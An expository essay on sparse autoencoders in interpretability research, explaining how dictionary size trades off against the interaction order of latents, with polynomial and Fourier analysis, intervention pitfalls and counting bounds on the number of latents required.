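# Dictionary size and interaction order in sparse autoencoders

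## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of counting combinations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to describe that activity as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. It is a leading tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training, and that size affects what the entries stand for. A small dictionary may have separate entries for "blue" and "square", while a larger one may have a single entry for "blue square". An effect that depended on two entries together in the small dictionary can then be read from one in the larger dictionary, but there are more entries to read.

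### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), which can be treated as a vector in 512-dimensional space. Individual neurons are usually hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that a single neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

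Researchers therefore look for directions in the space instead of single neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: that the text is French, say, or that the shape in a picture is blue. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction of its own, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as

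$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + a_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input and $w_i$ is its direction. Working out that a text is French may take a good deal of nonlinear computation. The hypothesis concerns only the last step, from feature strengths to the vector. Elhage and colleagues also note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which matters a great deal once "blue square" is a candidate alongside "blue" and "square".

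A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly has many more properties to track. In superposition, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that a reading along one direction picks up a little of the others. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is active with strength $t$, the reading along its own direction is $t$ and the reading along each of the others is $-t/2$. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, and recovery is exact. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that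 input from one with no active features.

So superposition works when few features are active together. Elhage and colleagues observed this when they trained small networks to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the two most important. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the networks stored additional ones in non-orthogonal directions.

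### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this packing without knowing the features beforehand. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activation vector $x$ and computes $m$ numbers, none of them negative, where $m$ is usually much larger than the number of dimensions:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Shi and colleagues calculate that when two sparse features are stored in opposite directions along a single line, the best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU nonlinearity approaches all of it as the features become rarer.

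The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from those numbers:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_m(x)\,d_m$$

Each of the $m$ entries is a latent, which consists of an activation $f_i$ that varies with the input and a fixed decoder direction $d_i$. The number of latents, $m$, is the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024.

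Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss with two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on using too much of the dictionary at once, weighted by $\lambda$. The dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so without the penalty $x$ could be written as a sum of them in many ways, with no reason to prefer a sum whose terms are meaningful.

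The literature uses three notions of sparsity. L0 is the number of latents with non-zero activation on an input, averaged over inputs. L1 is the sum of the activations, which many autoencoders penalise instead of L0 because a count provides no useful gradient for training. TopK drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input, setting the others to zero. With an L1 penalty, training could reduce the penalty without changing the output by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to match. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

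In their three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Roughly 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Dictionary size is therefore the number of latents available, many of which may go unused.

A latent is also different from a feature, although Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues use "feature" for both, as does much of the early literature. A researcher sets the number of latents, but nobody knows how many features a trained network has, and whether a given latent matches a feature has to be established by experiment. One reason not to assume a match is a 2026 experiment, cited by Shi and colleagues, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully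 trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### What a linear decoder leaves out

The decoder has one term for each latent and no others. If a latent for "star" is active with strength 2, it adds $2\,d_{\text{star}}$ to the reconstruction, whether or not a latent for "coffee" is also active. The decoder has no term such as $f_{\text{star}} \times f_{\text{coffee}}$ that would contribute only when both are active. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that this design follows from the linear representation hypothesis: if the network builds its vectors by adding feature directions, a decoder that adds directions has the right form to decompose them.

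In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) question this assumption with the example of "Starbucks". Suppose the network's direction for the coffee chain is not the sum of its directions for stars and for coffee. A dictionary that holds only "star" and "coffee" then cannot reconstruct the Starbucks vector, or distinguish the company from a sentence that mentions a star and a cup of coffee. An ordinary autoencoder can solve this by giving Starbucks its own latent.

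A sparse autoencoder can represent combinations of features because its encoder, unlike its decoder, is nonlinear. Let "star" and "coffee" each be 0 or 1, and suppose the encoder can read both off the activation vector. A latent with activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{star} + \text{coffee} - 1)$ then equals 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. This is a composite latent, one that stands for a combination of other features. Because the decoder is linear, each combination represented this way takes up its own entry in the dictionary.

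Latents contribute additively to the reconstructed vector, but later layers of the network process that vector nonlinearly, so two latents can strengthen or suppress each other's influence on the output. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) describes a way to measure these interactions by keeping different subsets of the latents, recording the network's behaviour for each, and calculating the share of the variation that the best additive model of individual effects leaves unexplained. This share must be zero if everything downstream acts as a linear map plus a constant over the tested activations, but language models are not generally guaranteed to meet that condition.

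### Checking a network by listing its features

Interactions matter so much because Elhage and colleagues hoped a complete dictionary would give them grounds for saying that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. Testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas a full list of the network's features would let researchers make claims about every unit of the computation. Elhage and colleagues noted that a model that represents the world will have features for deception, because deception exists, so the useful claim would be that those features take no part in certain circuits (the paths of computation that link features to one another and to the output). Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, repeats the hope and calls it vague and highly speculative. He also raises the possibility that there are too many features to understand, and looks to families of related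 features for a way to organise them.

Bricken and colleagues want a dictionary because the volume of activation space grows exponentially with its dimension, and they see no way to search it unless it breaks up into independent components that can each be understood alone. This argument depends mainly on independence, because inspecting each of the $m$ latents in a dictionary once is enough only if the latents have separate effects. If the effect of one latent depends on which others are active, the inspector has to look at combinations as well.

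Koromilas and colleagues train dictionaries of 16,384 latents, a modest size by current standards. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 16{,}383}{2} = 134{,}209{,}536$$

or about 134 million, and the number of triples is about 7.3 × 10¹¹. At one second each, the pairs would occupy an inspector for more than four years without a break, and the triples for some 23,000 years. A dictionary of 34 million latents has about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Looking at a single input helps, though less than one might expect: with 64 latents active, as in these dictionaries, one token still presents 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples.

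These figures are upper bounds, since most pairs of latents presumably don't interact. Koromilas and colleagues found some evidence for this using an autoencoder with explicit product terms in its decoder. Of roughly 50 million candidate pairs, 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction strength, well under one per cent. That number is far more manageable, but it isn't enough to make the original plan work. Somebody still has to find the pairs that matter, and a single overlooked combination is enough to invalidate a claim that a model will *never* do something, even if that combination hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.

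Some critics doubt that the list would be enough even so. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition*, point out that a search for individually meaningful vectors may miss how a network ties features together. For instance, a network may mark which attributes belong to which object with vectors that work like reference numbers and have no meaning in terms of the input. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, goes further, arguing that a chess program may prefer one move to another because of a long tree search, with no internal variable that represents the reason, so even a complete list of features might not explain the choice.

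### Three colours and three shapes

Smith's essay also isolates the issue with a small example, a network that represents coloured shapes. Each shape is a circle, square or triangle, coloured red, green or blue, and its activation vector is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two obvious dictionaries for this network. One has six latents, three for colours and three for shapes, and a blue square activates two. The other has nine composite latents, one for each coloured shape, and a blue square activates one.

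Both dictionaries reconstruct the network's activity perfectly, since the "blue square" direction in the larger one is just the blue direction plus the square direction. The nine latents therefore carry no information that the six lack. In the Starbucks example, the network was assumed to have an extra direction that only a composite latent could capture. Here the network has only colour and shape directions, and the composites exist only in the dictionary. Training for sparsity still tends to favour the larger dictionary, because its L0 is one and the smaller dictionary's is two.

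The composites do make some things easier for a later neuron to detect. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows a similar set of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe and asks what a later neuron could pick out by a weighted sum. Suppose the neuron should fire for blue squares and red circles, but not for blue circles or red squares. With nine latents this is easy, because the neuron only needs a positive weight on the two wanted latents and zero on the others. With six it is impossible. The weights for blue and square would have to add up to more than the firing threshold, and so would those for red and circle, so the four weights together would exceed twice the threshold. Blue with circle and red with square use the same four weights, so at least one of those pairs would also exceed the threshold and make the neuron fire when it should not.

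Getting the right answer from six latents requires a product term such as blue × square, which is non-zero only when both latents are on. The interaction order is roughly the number of variables that must be multiplied together in one term. It is two for the six-latent dictionary and one for the nine-latent dictionary, even though the network and the task are the same.

The larger dictionary also makes it harder to tell whether the shape is blue, because this requires adding up three latents instead of reading one. Olah notes that in a code with one neuron for every coloured shape, a linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to predict a chosen property) would certainly find "red", but it would still seem wrong to say that the code has a "red" feature.

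Smith considers the limit of enlarging the dictionary, following an observation by Leo Gao, who has trained very large sparse autoencoders. With enough latents, an autoencoder could assign one to every data point. L0 would be one, so no two latents would ever be active together and there would be no interactions to examine. But the dictionary would be a copy of the data and would explain nothing about it. Using nine latents for nine coloured shapes is a small example of this limit. A lower L0 therefore doesn't establish that such a dictionary is a simpler description of the network, since it may only have moved the difficulty from the interactions to the list of entries.

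## What interaction order means and why it depends on the variables

In Smith's example of the coloured shapes, one dictionary needed a product of two latents to pick out blue squares and red circles, and the other needed no product. To compare dictionaries in general, we need an exact measure of how much multiplication a function requires. For functions of on/off variables, the measure is the degree of a polynomial. The degree depends on which variables the function is written in, and each dictionary provides its own list of variables.

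### On/off functions as polynomials

A Boolean function takes a list of bits and returns a bit. Latents have graded activations, but a first analysis can treat each one as on (1) or off (0) and let the function return any real number, such as the score a network gives to a word.

Every function of this kind is a polynomial. For two variables $x$ and $y$ there are four states, and for each state there is a product that equals 1 in that state and 0 in the others. Multiplying each product by the function's value in its state and adding the results gives

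$$f(x,y) = f(1,1)\,xy + f(1,0)\,x(1-y) + f(0,1)\,(1-x)y + f(0,0)\,(1-x)(1-y)$$

Each variable equals its own square, because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$. The polynomial can therefore be written in multilinear form, where each term is a number times a product of different variables. For example, OR is $x + y - xy$.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) shows that each function has exactly one such polynomial. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ states, so a function is a list of $2^n$ values. There are also $2^n$ products of different variables, including the empty product, which is the constant 1. These products can generate every possible list of values, and fewer than $2^n$ products could not, so none is redundant and only one set of coefficients gives any particular function.

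The interaction order of a function is its degree, which is the number of variables in the largest product whose coefficient is not zero. OR has order two. The majority vote of three bits is $xy + xw + yw - 2xyw$, which has order three. According to O'Donnell, a function has degree at most $k$ exactly when it is a weighted sum of functions that each depend on at most $k$ variables. A function of order one is therefore a sum of separate effects, one for each variable.

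A function that depends on at most $k$ of its variables is a $k$-junta. Its degree can't exceed $k$, but a function of low degree may still depend on many variables. For example, the sum $x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{100}$ has degree one and depends on all hundred. Degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term. Breadth is the size of the junta, which is the number of latents that somebody has to read.

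When a function's output is itself a bit, its degree limits how many variables it can depend on. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) cites the result that a Boolean function of degree $d$ depends on at most a constant times $2^d$ variables, and O'Donnell gives as an exercise the proof that one of degree one depends on at most one variable. These results assume that every combination of bits can occur, and dictionaries with composite latents routinely violate that assumption. In the dictionary of nine coloured shapes, for example, only one latent is on at a time. The answer to "Is it blue?" is the sum of the latents for blue circle, blue square and blue triangle. That sum is always 0 or 1, and it has degree one but depends on three variables.

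### Same degree, different terms

O'Donnell mostly codes bits as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. The conversion $s = 1 - 2x$ makes off +1 and on −1. A product of these variables is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are on, so multiplication computes parity. The multilinear polynomial in these variables is the Fourier expansion of the function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares it to expanding a curve into sines and cosines, with parities in place of the waves.

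The choice of coding has a large effect on how long a polynomial looks. In 0/1 variables, AND is the single term $xy$. In ±1 variables, with the output in the same coding, it has four:

$$\mathrm{AND}(s_1,s_2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 s_1 + \tfrac12 s_2 - \tfrac12 s_1 s_2$$

Parity is the reverse. In ±1 variables the parity of $k$ bits is the single term $s_1 s_2 \cdots s_k$. To find the 0/1 version, substitute $1 - 2x_i$ for each $s_i$ and convert the output as well:

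$$\mathrm{parity}(x_1,\dots,x_k) = \tfrac12\Big[1 - \prod_{i}(1-2x_i)\Big] = \sum_i x_i - 2\sum_{i<j} x_i x_j + 4\sum_{i<j<l} x_i x_j x_l - \dots$$

Every non-empty set of variables contributes a term, with coefficient $(-2)^{\text{size}-1}$. That makes $2^k - 1$ terms, or 1,023 for ten variables.

| Function of $k \ge 2$ variables | Terms in 0/1 | Terms in ±1 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction (AND) | 1 | $2^k$ | $k$ |
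| Parity (XOR) | $2^k - 1$ | 1 | $k$ |

The order is the same in both columns because each coding rescales and shifts the other, one variable at a time. Replacing $x_i$ with $(1 - s_i)/2$ in a product of $k$ variables gives one product of the same $k$ variables plus shorter ones, and the reverse substitution does the same. The order is therefore a better measure than the number of terms, which would make AND simple or complicated depending on how "off" is written.

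The degree depends on the kind of arithmetic. *Constant-depth circuits for Boolean functions and quantum memory devices using multi-qubit gates* (2023) lists a third polynomial for the same functions, in an arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$. There the parity of $k$ bits is $x_1 + \dots + x_k$, which has degree one, while the conjunction still has degree $k$. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a function with most of its weight at high degree may be simple from another point of view. Ordinary addition is the natural choice for sparse autoencoders because their decoders add real-valued vectors.

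The Fourier expansion has the practical advantage of showing how much of a function lies at each order. If all states are equally likely, different parities are uncorrelated, so the function's variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. For AND, the two single-variable terms and the pair term each have a squared coefficient of one quarter, so the best additive model explains two thirds of the variance. For the parity of two bits, it explains none, even though both functions have order two. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* estimates the share of variance that an additive model leaves unexplained in language models.

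A Fourier coefficient is an average over the states of the other variables, and averaging can hide an interaction. *Walsh coefficients and circuits for several alleles* (2024) gives an example from genetics, where the function is an organism's fitness and the variables are gene variants. Suppose two variants together add $\varepsilon$ to fitness beyond their separate effects when a third variant is absent, and subtract the same amount when it is present. If $x$, $y$ and $w$ are 1 when the first, second and third variants are present and 0 when they are absent, the function is $\varepsilon\,xy(1-2w)$, or $\varepsilon\,xy - 2\varepsilon\,xyw$. It has order three in both codings, but only the 0/1 coding has a term for the pair $xy$. In the Fourier expansion the coefficient for that pair is zero, and the interaction between the first two variants appears only in the third-order term.

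### Adding a variable for a product

If we add a third variable $z$ that equals $xy$ on every input, we can write $f = xy$ as $f = z$, and its order falls from two to one. The inputs and the value of $f$ on each of them stay the same.

Optimisation researchers have long used this substitution because they have good methods for minimising quadratic polynomials and much weaker ones for higher degrees. Boros and Gruber (2014), in *On Quadratization of Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, describe how replacing $xy$ with a new variable $z$ reduces the degree of every term that contains both $x$ and $y$ by one. For example, the third-order term $xyw$ becomes the second-order term $zw$. *Quadratization of Symmetric Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2014) credits Rosenberg with proving that adding variables can reduce any function of on/off variables to quadratic form. A composite latent in a dictionary plays the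 same role as the extra variable, lowering the order of interactions that include all the features it combines.

The order falls further for parity. The parity of $k$ variables has order $k$, but with a latent $p = s_1 s_2 \cdots s_k$ it equals $p$ and has order one. For ten variables, a single term replaces the 1,023 terms of the 0/1 polynomial. A latent lowers the order only of functions that contain its product, so a latent for $xy$ does not help with $yw$. The number of latents needed to lower the order of a whole family of functions must therefore be calculated separately.

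Any function $f$, however complicated and of however many variables, has interaction order one in a dictionary with a latent equal to $f$. For example, if a dictionary had a latent for "the model is about to answer wrongly", an auditor could read that fact from one entry but would not learn how the network came to be wrong.

It is also possible to do this for all functions at once. Take the formula that built the polynomial at the start, and make each of its products into a latent, so that latent $h_a$ is on in state $a$ and off in every other. This is a one-hot code, and in it

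$$f = \sum_a f(a)\,h_a$$

so every function of the listed states has order at most one, including a table of values filled in by tossing a coin. Twenty on/off variables would take 1,048,576 latents. The dictionary with one latent for every data point, which Smith considers, is a one-hot code over the training data. An input that isn't on the list may turn on no latent at all, in which case the formula returns zero whatever the right answer is. A function's having order one relative to some dictionary is therefore no evidence of simplicity unless something limits what the dictionary may contain.

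### States that no input produces

Three on/off variables have eight states. If $z = xy$ on every input, only four of them can occur, namely $(0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. The proof that the polynomial is unique needed a value at each of the eight states to determine the eight coefficients. With only four values, the polynomial is no longer unique.

The expressions $xy - z$, $z - xz$, $z - yz$ and $z - xyz$ are zero in every state that occurs. Adding any multiple of them to a formula for $f$ doesn't change its value in those states. So $z$, $xy$, $xyz$ and $5z - 4xy$ are all correct formulas for the same function, with degrees from one to three.

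Boros and Gruber discuss another expression of this kind, $xy - 2xz - 2yz + 3z$, which is zero when $z = xy$ and at least one in the other four states. In optimisation, the solver can set $z$ independently of $x$ and $y$, so the method adds a large multiple of this expression as a penalty to rule out those four states. When someone fits a formula to a network's behaviour on ordinary inputs, those states never occur. The expression is then zero throughout the data, so its coefficient can't be determined however much data there is.

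The apparent interaction order of $f$ is the lowest degree of any polynomial in the latents that equals $f$ in every state that inputs produce. For $f = xy$, this order is one if the dictionary contains $z$, and two if it contains only $x$ and $y$.

All three formulas fit the data perfectly, but their predictions differ when a researcher intervenes. When both $x$ and $y$ are on, the state is $(1,1,1)$. Switching off $z$ alone changes it to $(1,1,0)$, which no input produces. For this state, the formula $z$ predicts 0, $xy$ predicts 1, and $5z - 4xy$ predicts −4.

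Philosophers of causation have studied a general form of this problem. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) consider a model that includes LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and their total. Standard causal models allow an experimenter to set every variable at once, but nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. Setting only the total is ambiguous, because different combinations of LDL and HDL give the same total. "Set $z$ to 0" is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean removing $x$, removing $y$ or removing both. Beckers and colleagues add the constraints to the model, along with an operation that disconnects a variable from the equation that normally determines it. The experimenter then has to specify which variables change to satisfy the constraints.

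The analogy is limited because the cholesterol constraint holds by definition, so no experiment could break it. In a neural network, $z = xy$ holds only because the encoder computes $z$ that way. A researcher can subtract the latent's contribution, $z\,d_z$, from the activation vector and run the later layers on what remains. This experiment gives a definite result, but the result may describe a state the network never otherwise reaches.

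Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common intervention methods for this effect, including replacing a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves. They also proved that copying single coordinates from one natural state into another will eventually produce an unnatural state, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. The four states of $(x,y,z)$ are a small discrete example of a set that isn't a box, since copying $z = 0$ from $(1,0,0)$ into $(1,1,1)$ gives $(1,1,0)$, which is not one of the four.

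Grant and colleagues argue that a departure from the natural states doesn't always invalidate such an experiment. It is harmless to a claim about behaviour if it doesn't affect the later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't. The same departure can be either, depending on the claim. With a dictionary that contains composites, this risk arises in routine work, since removing a "Starbucks" latent while leaving "star" and "coffee" on may test a state like $(1,1,0)$.

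### Reconstruction, output and encoding

In work on sparse autoencoders, the function $f$ can be the vector that the decoder reconstructs, the effect of the latents on the network's output, or the rule that computes a latent. Each of these has its own interaction order.

An ordinary decoder builds the reconstruction by adding up one term per latent, so its order is one for any dictionary. Composite latents can reduce its error or the number of latents it uses, but not its order. The decoder of Koromilas and colleagues also has terms that multiply two or three activations together, each adding its own direction to the reconstruction, so its order is two or three.

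The effect on the output depends on the layers that come after. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures it for six behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject, in each of three language models. For each prompt, the experimenters took the 16 most active latents and removed the contributions of 384 random subsets of them, one subset at a time. They fitted an additive model to 256 of the results and tested it on the other 128. Across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the additive model missed a median of about 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation. The latents do interact, but on these tasks their separate effects account for most of the variation.

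A second part of the experiment shows that order depends on the choice of variables. The experimenters kept the 16 contributions' total and the space they span, but divided that total among 16 randomly rotated directions instead of the latents' own. The network and activations stayed the same. The additive model left more unexplained in all 18 combinations. In Mistral-7B, the unexplained share rose from 2.2% to 12.0% for subject–verb agreement, but only from 6.5% to 6.6% for a number-comparison task. Learned latents are therefore better variables than random ones for an additive description, though how much better varies greatly with the task.

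Interaction order also depends on the size of the intervention. When the experimenters removed only half of each contribution, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine settings, which is expected if the later layers are nearly linear over short distances. In another test, they added up to 16 steering directions (vectors that push a model towards some behaviour) to Llama-3.1 8B and recorded its accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including all the pairwise terms still left 39%. An order measured with small interventions may therefore not hold for large ones.

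Removing every possible subset of sixteen latents creates all 65,536 of their on/off states, so the polynomial is unique again. But if the sixteen include a composite and its parts, many of those states never occur on any input, and the measured order also reflects the network's response to them.

Interactions in the output can also come from the network's own redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an example in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something in a sentence. Some of the attention heads involved, which move information between tokens, are backups that matter more when the primary heads are missing. Removing all eleven primary and backup heads together reduced the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, while the effects of removing them one at a time add up to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive.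 A dictionary with a decoder of order one can still reconstruct the activations around such a circuit well.

The rule that computes a latent is the least visible of the three. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, object that dictionaries describe which features are present, but not how the network forms them or what they do afterwards. They study bilinear layers, which multiply two linear readings of the input and have no other nonlinearity. With one dictionary for the layer's input and another for its output, an output latent is

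$$f^{\text{out}}_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{a,b} B_{abc}\, f^{\text{in}}_a f^{\text{in}}_b\Big)$$

where $B_{abc}$ is a number that follows from the layer's weights and the two dictionaries. Before the ReLU, the rule has order two exactly. One circuit that Pearce and colleagues found this way reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word when the current word is "not", which requires the negation and the sentiment to act jointly. The layers in most language models are less convenient. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that their nonlinear activations typically introduce interactions of all orders.

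Pearce and colleagues also rewrite these sums so that no two different variables multiply each other. In the simplest case, $xy = \tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$. With $x + y$ and $x - y$ as the variables, the cross term is gone, but the degree is still two because the squares of graded variables can't be simplified away. A linear change of variables can thus remove every cross term without lowering the degree. Lowering the degree requires a new variable that is a nonlinear function of the old ones, such as $z = xy$.

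The two dictionaries for coloured shapes differ as follows, with Olah's neuron standing for the network's output.

| Function | Order with six latents | Order with nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder's reconstruction | 1 | 1 |
| Firing of the neuron | 2 | 1 |
| Rule that computes a latent from colour and shape | 1 | 2 |

With the nine-latent dictionary, the neuron's formula no longer needs a product, but the encoder has to combine a colour with a shape before it can turn on "blue square". A ReLU can do this without multiplication, as it did for "star" and "coffee", although some combinations are harder for an encoder to compute. Koromilas and colleagues put the product in the decoder instead, so "star" and "coffee" can stay separate latents.

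A composite latent does not guarantee an output of order one either. Suppose a later layer responds when a text mentions both Starbucks and a lawsuit. Its response has order three in terms of "star", "coffee" and "lawsuit". A "Starbucks" latent reduces the order to two, and the dictionary would need a latent for lawsuits about Starbucks to reduce it to one.

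## How many extra latents a lower order costs

If a researcher knows in advance that lawsuits about Starbucks matter, one latent for them is enough. But researchers usually train a dictionary before they know which functions of its features they will need, so the more general problem is a fixed dictionary that has to work for all of them. For on/off features, counting arguments determine the number of latents this requires to within a small factor.

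### Conjunctions in blocks

With 20 on/off features as the only latents, every function has order at most 20. The one-hot code reduces this to order at most one but uses 1,048,575 latents. That is one fewer than the number of states, because the constant term can cover one state.

To build a dictionary between these extremes, cut the $n$ features into $k$ blocks of equal size. Give each block a latent for every conjunction of its features, including the single features themselves. A block of $n/k$ features has $2^{n/k} - 1$ non-empty subsets, so the whole dictionary has

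$$k\,(2^{n/k} - 1)$$

latents. Suppose the 20 features form two blocks, 1 to 10 and 11 to 20. The product $x_1 x_4 x_7 x_{12} x_{20}$ has five factors, but the dictionary has one latent for $x_1 x_4 x_7$ and another for $x_{12} x_{20}$, so the same term is a product of two latents. In general the factors of any term fall into at most $k$ blocks, and those in one block combine into a single latent. Every function is a weighted sum of such terms, so none has order above $k$.

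The blocks need not be exactly equal. *Generating all subsets of a finite set with disjoint unions* (Ellis and Sudakov, 2010) gives the size as $(k+r)2^q - k$ when $n = qk + r$. For 20 features in three blocks, that is 317 latents.

### A minimum from counting products

A much smaller dictionary can't do the same job, because it has too few products. From $m$ latents one can form $\binom{m}{i}$ products of $i$ different latents, and a function of order at most $k$ is a weighted sum of products of up to $k$. Generating every function on $2^n$ states takes at least $2^n$ products, so $m$ latents are enough for all functions only if

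$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} \ge 2^n$$

For 20 features and order two, the minimum is 1,448 latents, which give 1,049,077 products; 1,447 latents give 1,047,629, which is too few. The argument holds whatever the latents stand for. If they have graded activations, their squares also count as products, but this lowers the minimum only to 1,447.

| Order | Latents in the block construction | Minimum from counting |
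|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 21 |
| 5 | 75 | 43 |
| 4 | 124 | 72 |
| 2 | 2,046 | 1,448 |
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

Lowering the order takes few extra latents at first and very many at the last step. In the block construction, going from order 20 to order 10 takes ten more latents, going from order 4 to order 2 takes 1,922 more, and going from order 2 to order 1 takes more than a million. The increase grows because halving the order doubles the size of each block, which squares the number of states in it. This unevenness matters for any claim that complexity is conserved.

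The two columns also stay close for larger $n$. For a fixed order $k$, the counting minimum grows like $(k!)^{1/k}\, 2^{n/k}$, or roughly $(k/e)\,2^{n/k}$ (Ellis, 2008, *Note on generating all subsets of a finite set with disjoint unions*). The block construction has about $k\,2^{n/k}$ latents, so it is within a factor of about $e \approx 2.7$ of the minimum.

### Parity latents can be cheaper

If every latent is a conjunction, the problem becomes one about sets. Multiplying two conjunctions gives the conjunction of all their features, so every subset of the features has to be a union of at most $k$ subsets in the dictionary. *Optimizing diversity* (2007) recounts Erdős's conjecture that for $k = 2$ the smallest dictionary comes from splitting the features into two nearly equal blocks. Frein, Lévêque and Sebő extended the conjecture to every $k$ and proved it for $n$ up to $3k$, according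 to Ellis and Sudakov. Their proof covers 20 features at order ten, where a dictionary of conjunctions needs at least 30 latents.

A dictionary of 21 latents can express every product of the 20 features with at most ten factors if it includes a parity latent. If the features take the values +1 and −1, the parity latent $p$ is the product of all 20. Each variable squared is 1, so a product of 13 features equals $p$ times the product of the other seven, for eight factors in total. The same substitution reduces any product of more than ten features to ten factors or fewer. The 21 latents have exactly as many products of at most ten factors as there are products of the 20 features, counting the empty product in both cases.

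The drawback is that a sparse autoencoder's encoder can't compute $p$ from the 20 features. For two features, let $g$ be a latent's value before the ReLU, which is a weighted sum plus a constant. Then

$$g(1,0) + g(0,1) = g(0,0) + g(1,1)$$

A parity latent needs both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the latent fires when it should not. Conjunctions do not have this problem. The encoder could still detect a parity if an earlier layer of the network had computed it and stored it along a dedicated direction.

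### When few states occur

The requirement to serve all $2^n$ states is unrealistic, because features are sparse and most combinations never occur. If only $N$ states occur, a function is a list of $N$ numbers, and the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} \ge N$$

Smith's coloured shapes have nine states. The condition gives a minimum of four latents at order two and eight at order one, and both are attainable. At order two, latents for red, green, circle and square are enough, because blue is the absence of red and green, and a triangle is neither a circle nor a square. The dictionaries of six and nine latents are slightly larger than these minimums because the first has a latent for every colour and every shape, and the second has one for every combination.

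Now suppose that at most four of 20 features are ever on together. There are 6,196 such states. The features alone already give every function order at most four, since a product of five is always zero. Order one takes 6,195 latents instead of a million. For order two the count gives a minimum of 111, and Füredi and Katona (2006) found the best that conjunctions can do. They proved that, for $n \ge 8$, the smallest family of sets whose unions in pairs produce every set of up to four elements has

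$$1 + n + \binom{n}{2} - \Big\lfloor \tfrac{4}{3}n \Big\rfloor$$

members. For 20 features that is 185, one of which is the empty set, so the dictionary needs 184 latents. Without the restriction to four active features, the block construction used 2,046.

For a language model, a dataset can't contain more states than tokens. If a billion tokens were all in different states, a dictionary would need at least 44,721 latents at order two, far fewer than the 34 million in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary. At order one, it would need at least 999,999,999 latents.

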